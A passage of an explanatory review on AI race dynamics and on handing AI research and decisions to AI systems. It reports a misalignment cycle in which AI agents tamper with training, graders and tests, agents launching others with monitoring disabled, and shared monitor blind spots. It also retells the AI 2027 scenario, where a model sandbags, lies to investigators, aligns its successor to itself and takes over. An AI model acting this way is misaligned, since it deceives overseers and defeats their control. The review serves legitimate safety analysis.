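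In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob knows more because he learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, he would open the box unless he had learned that it didn't contain the 8, and she would gain 2.33 on average by letting him decide.

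But Bob's values differ from Alice's. He is equally likely to value opening the box 4 more than she does or 3 less. In the first case he always opens it, so his knowledge makes no difference. In the second he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, so he misses many good boxes. Alice can expect 1.92 if Bob decides, so she should decide for herself. If the differences were only 0.5 more or 1 less, Bob would make the same choices as if he shared her values, so the misalignment would not hurt Alice and she should delegate.

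Competition can reverse Alice's decision even if Bob doesn't improve. Suppose deciding for herself takes longer, so a rival gets to the box first 5% of the time. Deciding alone is now worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.90, less than the 1.92 she can expect from Bob.

Reach can matter even more. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but she can access three boxes and he can access those three plus two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect 0.67 and Bob 1.90. She would do better by delegating even if Bob kept 1 for himself. An AI that can run experiments no human would think of has this kind of advantage. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can make the outcome much worse if it gives the agent access to options that are very bad for the person who delegated.

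When the stakes are higher, competition can justify a surprising amount of risk. Suppose that handing its research over to an AI is worth 10 to a company if the AI is aligned and −100 if it is not. Without rivals, the company gets 0 by refusing, so it delegates only if the chance of misalignment is below 9%. Now suppose that refusing means certain defeat by a rival, which is worth −40 to the company. It then delegates if the chance is below 45%. These figures are invented, and a real company would not know the chance of misalignment. They also leave out the public, which would suffer much of the harm from a misaligned AI.

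The theory's test is much stricter for universal delegation, which means being willing to let an agent decide any problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires near-perfect alignment. Once the person delegating knew the agent's beliefs and values, they would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of actions. This makes the bottleneck argument troubling. Each handover may pass the looser test for a particular kind of task, but a company that keeps removing the slowest human step ends up close to universal delegation without ever applying the stricter test.

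Experience is only a partial substitute for that test. Someone who delegates many small decisions can compare the results and learn whom to trust. Herrmann and colleagues note that this works less well as the stakes rise, since a single failure may be too damaging to learn from. A good record is also little help in judging a system that behaves well only while its opportunities to misbehave are small.

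### How misaligned AI could pass its aims to its successors

AI research is an especially risky thing to delegate, because its product is the next AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks that AI could become capable of recursive self-improvement in the near future. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a "misalignment cycle" could follow:

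1. A company gives its AI agents the work of training and testing the next model, without knowing that the agents are misaligned.
2. The agents influence the training. They could tamper with the data or with the system that scores the new model's answers, or they could simply do poor work on alignment.
3. They sabotage the tests, so that the new model appears safe.
4. The company puts the new model to work on its own successor. The new model is more capable than the last and has the same access.

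The third step may hardly be needed. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish released models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The second step is hard because an AI that wanted its successor to share its aims would face its own version of the alignment problem, which developers have not solved. It might prefer not to build a successor it could not control. Weakening a safety project would be easier, because the AI would not need to know how to instill an exact set of aims. Misalignment could also spread without any AI planning it. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

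Alignment might compound as well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach.

The risk of handing AI research to AI depends heavily on whether misalignment accumulates across generations or each aligned generation makes the next one safer. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of becoming misaligned, and every later generation inherits the problem. The chance that the current model is misaligned is then 23% after five generations and 40% after ten. If instead each aligned generation halves the risk for the next, the total never reaches 10%. A company that hands over its research is betting on the second pattern, and it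 may not be able to tell from its tests which pattern holds.

### Whether competition weeds out bad AI

One objection is that competition should discourage reckless delegation to AI, because companies that rely on unreliable systems will ship broken products and lose customers to more careful rivals.

Markets do punish bad software when failures are quick, visible and expensive for the company responsible. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes, and the firm soon had to merge with Getco, a competitor that also used automated trading. The market had punished the faulty software, but trading remained as automated as before.

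Competition is much worse at removing a system that performs well until it fails badly. Suppose the companies that grow by 20% a year because they delegate also each run a 1% annual risk of ruin. After ten years, about 90% of them survive, and each survivor is 6.2 times its original size. A cautious company growing by 10% a year is only 2.6 times its original size, so investors comparing the two would favor delegation. If the delegating companies all rely on similar models, they may fail at the same time, and a loss of control would harm the cautious companies too.

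Market pressure probably makes AI more competent, which protects customers from many ordinary accidents but also makes delegating decisions to AI more attractive. Market pressure cannot filter out a hidden aim that has not yet affected anyone's profits, which is the kind of misalignment that matters most here.

### Whether competing AIs would check one another

Another hope is that no single AI would hold all the power. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a system in which varied models from different companies monitor each other and inspect each other's internal workings. Humans would lose control only if all the models turned against them at once. This would be safer than relying on one model, as long as the models do not have the same weaknesses.

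If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, all three miss about 5%, which is 50 times as many. Adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot barely helps. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that such a failure is hard to notice because a shared mistake can look exactly like agreement to a human supervisor.

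Monitors could also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch, or lose the ability to watch them. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched other agents with monitoring disabled. A monitor that blocked more actions could stop an agent from searching for ways around its restrictions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect that this would slow the work down. Competition between AI companies might produce a wider variety of monitors but also give each company a reason to use the less intrusive ones.

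### When to hand over

Greenblatt thinks refusing to defer to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive, and that humans will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems anyway. Deferring means letting AI do almost all the work of developing its successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He would defer only to systems slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, and they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Until then, companies could defer on some tasks and leave others, such as strategy, to humans.

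Greenblatt writes that deferring to such systems in a rush poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better. If a company cannot gain time, he thinks rushed deference is probably the best option left. He estimates that if the first systems are good enough, there is perhaps a more than 90% chance that AI could then manage the remaining risks with about a month's lead over rivals. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the first systems will be good enough. A month may also be a leading company's entire lead, and the company would have to divide it between making those systems trustworthy and letting them work.

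In the discussion of Kokotajlo's draft, Greenblatt suggests that it could be right to give up control despite a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo, who expects people to trust AI too early and hand it decisions too late, is more reluctant to call an early handover reasonable. He replies that people should not normalize trusting untrustworthy AI just because it will probably happen. He accepts that a desperate situation could justify it, such as an arms race about to turn into a world war, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

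His forecast about decisions seems to conflict with the bottleneck argument, which implies that humans should lose control of decisions early, but both can be right if some institutions face more competitive pressure than others. A company in a close race has strong reasons to let AI run its experiments, and it can do so without announcing that it now trusts AI with them. A government has no rival that will replace it within months for requiring human approval. The result could be what Kokotajlo calls the "worst of both worlds", a period when AI systems can already seize power but are not yet allowed to solve the problems they could solve.

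In his draft, Kokotajlo says an ideal world might choose never to hand decisions to AI, or might wait until there is strong assurance that a handover is a good idea. One commenter on the draft argued against permanent refusal on the grounds that, in the long term, humans can't be trusted with ever more destructive weapons.

A narrower version of refusal is to reserve a few decisions for people permanently. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies list the decisions they will not delegate, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic is considering such a requirement but has not said which decisions it would cover. Reserving a few decisions would slow work less than the bottleneck argument might suggest. If AI could finish a project in 5 days, adding a day of human deliberation would make it take 6, while leaving a tenth of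 the original work to people would make it take 14.5.

The people deciding would still need to exercise their own judgment. Pistillo and colleagues propose checking this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many they reject. American airports test their security staff in a similar way, by showing fake images of weapons on live X-ray screens.

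## Experiments and role-playing exercises

The race models and the case for delegation both rest on inferring behavior from incentives. Experiments and role-playing exercises instead put people or language models into a simplified competition and record what they choose. The designers decide what players can do and what counts as winning, so every result depends partly on these rules. Most of this evidence concerns the claim that rivalry lowers safety effort, and very little concerns handing decisions to AI.

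### People in a simplified race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

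The risk from playing Unsafe came at the end of the race, when the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race kept their earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

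The next table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game would be a stag hunt if players had to make one choice for the whole race. But they can switch in any round, which gives them a strong incentive to play Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round out of nine wins the race by half a step. With a maximum of 60%, that one round carries a setback risk of only 6.7%, and the player can expect about 103 units instead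 of 59.

Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round onward, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%.

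The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. This is only weak evidence that people respond to risk. Domingos and Han recruited the group later, after seeing that people's behavior differed from their original model's predictions, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

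### What went with unsafe choices

After finding no support for either prediction, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in how each race developed. Patterns found this way need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who look for enough of them will find some by chance.

People tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to a 70% chance. The pattern was weaker in a model that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that model, among players who had just played Safe, the odds were only 1.3 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. People who chose Unsafe in the first round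 also tended to choose it later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.3 times as high for each step a player was behind. This association was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate instead suggested more unsafe play when ahead. Domingos and Han caution that all of these are associations. Each choice depends on everything earlier in the race, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of one move on the next.

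A more basic limitation is that the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful, because everyone in it competed. Each participant had one rival and could win the same prize, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk. Someone working alone might also have chosen Unsafe more than half the time, since it was faster and paid more in every round. Testing the effect of competition would require a comparison group with the same choices and risks but no rival, perhaps one that earned the prize for covering a fixed distance.

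A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won, whereas the most important danger in an AI race is shared. If an Unsafe choice could also have wiped out the rival's earnings, some people might have been more careful out of concern for the other player. Others might have been less careful, because playing Safe would no longer have protected them. Losing the race protected a player completely, but coming second in an AI race would not protect anyone from a loss of control. In the evolutionary model that accompanies the experiment, for example, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90% is to start Safe and then copy the rival, which leaves a player half a step behind an Unsafe rival and immune to any setback.

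### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of maximum risk. The table shows how often the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
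| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% |

The main difference between people and models, which the averages don't show, is that individual people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models kept to a narrow range. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the races into eleven common patterns of play. People appeared in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones.

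Some models also responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its average of 33% implies that it almost never did at 60%. When two copies of the same model play each other, these choices match the better of the two fixed plans at every level of risk in the payoff table above, though the result does not show how the model arrived at them.

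Instructions mattered even more. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the least cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. If a company let a model make such choices, the wording of the model's instructions could affect safety more than the risk itself.

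The study also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate shows the steady rise one might expect if more competitors meant less safety. But the payments in each round also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the formal models.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the same game was framed with different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The seven newer models may have understood the game much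 better, but because their comprehension was not checked, their choices show how they respond to a particular prompt and are poor evidence of a general attitude to safety.

### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises give players more freedom. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research between safety and new capabilities. It can keep either decision secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming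 or the steam engine did.

A typical game had 8 to 12 players, who came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies and other groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. At least 39 games included people who were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. Most players, including those on the Chinese teams, were from Europe or the United States.

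| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Companies race each other when research is public | Almost always |
| Teams steal models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| The side that is behind attacks to stop the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one team breaking the agreement |
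| A team uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays final deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The last row is the most striking, because the facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay in almost every game. The deploying teams probably knew the danger, since many players already knew about AI risk and at least one team argued for safety in almost every game. The teams playing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it themselves until the end. These deployments are also the closest any of these exercises comes to a trust handoff, since the teams released a system that might be unsafe and then rolled dice to find out whether it was. Some teams paused earlier, before they reached the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often led to better outcomes.

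The rules explain much of this behavior. The designers gave each team victory conditions, made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to benefit. The rules also encouraged betrayal, because after teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat.

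Dice rolls usually decided how the game ended, even when everyone had kept to an agreement. Each team that deployed its system rolled separately for safety, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If each roll had an 80% chance of success, for example, two teams would both succeed only 64% of the time. The game provides no evidence about how likely AI is to be misaligned, because that probability was an input.

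The frequencies are also the impressions of the three facilitators, who designed the game, judged what happened in it and helped write the paper. They filled in their record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They left out games that used a feature added in 2023, a set of policies for governing AI that players could develop. This may have affected the results, because government teams in the included games often struggled to think of effective rules.

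The exercise is more useful for finding out what could happen than for estimating how often it would. One example is an attack by the side that is behind, which players came up with on their own during a game. This suggests that the idea occurs naturally to people in that position. Katzke and Futerman also predict such an attack from the incentives of rival states, but the two sources are not fully independent, since many of the players came from the community in which such arguments circulate.

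### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also used language models to play the leaders of rival states. These games are about war, not AI development, but they show how models might behave if governments relied on them in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

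In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When a player made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

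GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without a fixed end, it lost every match against the other two models and used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. The repeated RAND game similarly implies that restraint is harder to sustain when the race is likely to end soon. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Either way, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

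The rules favored escalation. Every game had a winner, and players won by gaining territory. In one scenario, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader was described in a profile as tolerant of risk. But the rules did not determine the result. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, the crisis escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack, and the game ended in 16 turns.

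Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in 2024, using a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's framing.

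An experiment's design can make escalation even more attractive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each make a single decision after nine scripted rounds of rising tension. Only the model's own side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. The researchers fixed these conditions to test whether the language of the prompt changes the decision. A decision to launch under these rules would be weak evidence of what a model would do against an enemy that could strike back. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

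## Written scenarios of a race that ends in AI takeover

In a written scenario the authors decide every move, whereas the players in a role-playing exercise can surprise its designers. The scenario's outcome is therefore no evidence of how people would behave or how likely a disaster is. Writing the story out in detail does test whether it is coherent, because the authors have to explain at each step why the people and AI systems involved would act as they do.

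### How rivalry drives the story of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, until AI takes over in 2030. The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started from scratch many times. After finishing this "race" ending, they wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches off in October 2027.

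In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the trained parameters DeepCent needs to run its own copies. American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail to do serious damage. OpenBrain fears another theft, and by September it has delegated its cybersecurity to its newest model, Agent-4, because Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker and the danger of Chinese infiltration is extreme. This is the scenario's clearest case of competition leading a company to entrust its security to an AI.

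In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI speeds up DeepCent's progress 10-fold and OpenBrain's 25-fold, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink. The White House still does not think it can slow down. Officials worry that a six-month lead could leave the country that is behind defenseless against cyberattacks, and they are more interested in extending America's lead than in a treaty.

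Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part of the training aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. In September two warning signs appear:

- Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when noise disturbs its internal workings. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back on purpose.
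- Probes of its internal computations show activity related to deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated tasks.

Either sign alone could be a quirk, but the safety team asks to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and government officials join OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee. Members who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

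Competition matters at this point only because somebody noticed a problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4. The company would then have no reason to stop, even if no rival were close behind.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, and has to solve its own version of the alignment problem. It gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working on this at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to the project. The work is also easy to disguise, since aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like aligning it to the company's rules.

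By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" They now treat the lead as too valuable to give up, although the argument for continuing in October was that it was too small to risk. Leaders who reason this way would race whatever the gap was, so the number of months matters less to the story than the committee's debate implies.

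Agent-5 becomes an adviser to most senior officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. China's AI tells Beijing the same thing about the United States. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal that replaces them both with a shared successor. The successor secretly serves the two systems' aims, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

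### Where the two handoffs happen

Both endings include a trust handoff and a decision handoff.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-4** | Designs Agent-5 | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| **Trust handoff** | September to December 2027, to Agent-4 and Agent-5 | April 2028, to Safer-4 |
| **Decision handoff** | By mid-2028, when officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice | June and July 2028, when AI systems negotiate a treaty |
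| **Result** | Human extinction | A small committee controls superintelligence |

The trust handoff in the race ending has no exact date. OpenBrain already depends on Agent-4 in September, before the committee votes, but people could probably still switch Agent-5 off in December. This fits the objection that a trust handoff is a matter of degree.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. This transparency slows research, because Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of only 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached.

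OpenBrain loses its lead, as the committee's minority had warned, but wins it back within months. The president has the government shut down the five next-best American projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. In the story, a country with far more hardware can slow down for a while and still regain its lead.

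A second rushed decision follows in April 2028, when Safer-3 designs the superintelligent Safer-4. AI systems wrote most of the evidence that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers cannot keep up with the work. Some beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. China takes a similar risk with DeepCent-2, which turns out to be misaligned and betrays China to the Americans. Both countries trust their AI under the same pressure, and the outcomes differ because the scenario was written so that one alignment method works and the other does not. The scenario gives a coherent account of why competitors might hand over power early, but it assumes the answer to whether their systems would be misaligned.

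### How many steps the story needs

A common criticism of detailed scenarios is that they depend on many uncertain steps. A story with six turning points, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only a 26% chance of happening in full. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* acknowledges that a concrete scenario can depict only one of many possible futures.

However, a takeover could happen without every event in this scenario. Without the theft, the whistleblower or the vote, OpenBrain could still have used a misaligned model to build the next one. If only three of the six steps are necessary, the chance rises to 51%. Those three seem to be that AI can do most AI research, that the AI is misaligned, and that the company keeps relying on it. Evidence about these steps matters far more than whether the scenario's other details come true.

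### How the predictions have held up

*AI 2027* made many predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared those for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Actual |
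|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June | October |

At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027.

The predictions about competitors are more relevant to the race. *AI 2027* put China about six months behind in mid-2026, which is within the range of actual measurements. In the scenario, the Chinese government also starts merging the country's AI research into one national project that year, but dozens of Chinese companies are still competing. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its domestic rivals, but the leading American companies are actually only weeks apart. *What Happens When Superhuman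 AIs Compete for Control* (2026) rewrites the story with two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. In a close domestic race, a company gives up more by slowing down alone, although a government can restrain companies in its own country more easily than it can restrain a foreign state.

The predictions for 2027 cannot be checked yet, and the authors have changed their forecasts a great deal. When they published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

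Critics had already questioned how much such dates depend on the group's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the group's forecasting model has 33 parameters. Changing just the one for whether the length of task that AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, agreed that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses". They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

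Forecast timelines became much shorter in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

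The main reason for the change was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the findings. The combined test score of Anthropic's internal models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

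The forecast depends heavily on that estimate. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR found that the score was rising 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before. At the low end, the same 80% share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by only 8%. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but left the specific evidence out of the public version. The result was also unlikely under the group's own model. Even Kokotajlo's version of it had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November.

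These forecasts are about capabilities, so if they came true, that would not confirm that AI will be misaligned or that companies will trust it too early. But faster progress would leave less time to examine a model like Agent-4 before it began designing its successor.

### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project considers both endings of *AI 2027* bad, since one leads to extinction and the other to an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published an alternative, *AI 2040*, which describes "Plan A". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

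Larsen also gives a reason to write a policy as a story. As Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, argues, a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once. The main steps of this one are:

1. The countries declare their AI chips and where they are, and let each other audit their data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the arrangement is meant to work without trust.
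2. They temporarily stop training new models. Data centers may continue to run existing ones, and inspectors check that they do nothing else.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint regulator. Companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
4. Each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal breaks down. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

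Planned Obsolescence describes the basic idea as old, an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Publishing research reinforces such a deal by making a lead harder to keep. In Gan's model, companies also slow down when a lead is harder to keep.

Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

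The authors sketch other strategies, which Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarizes. Plan B is to sabotage China's projects, Plan C is to use part of America's lead to work on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt indefinitely. The two endings of *AI 2027* roughly correspond to Plans D and C.

In a worked example, the AI Futures Project judges that an 18-month takeoff carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that risk assessments with a cap on the permitted risk would reduce it to 40%. Gan's model borrows from this example, so the model's results don't independently support these estimates. If these figures are roughly right, a cap greatly reduces the risk but leaves it higher than most people would accept, which strengthens the case for a longer delay.

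### How the deal could fail

Such a deal gives each party a reason to cheat. hardlyworking1 notes in *Executive summary* that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence. Public research makes this easier in one respect, because a secret project could use everyone else's discoveries and publish none of its own. The plan guards against this by tracking chips, since a hidden project would have far fewer of them. Like the threat of sabotage, this defense weakens as algorithms improve.

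The deal could also collapse openly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the race to superintelligence would then be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Some invented figures show the difference:

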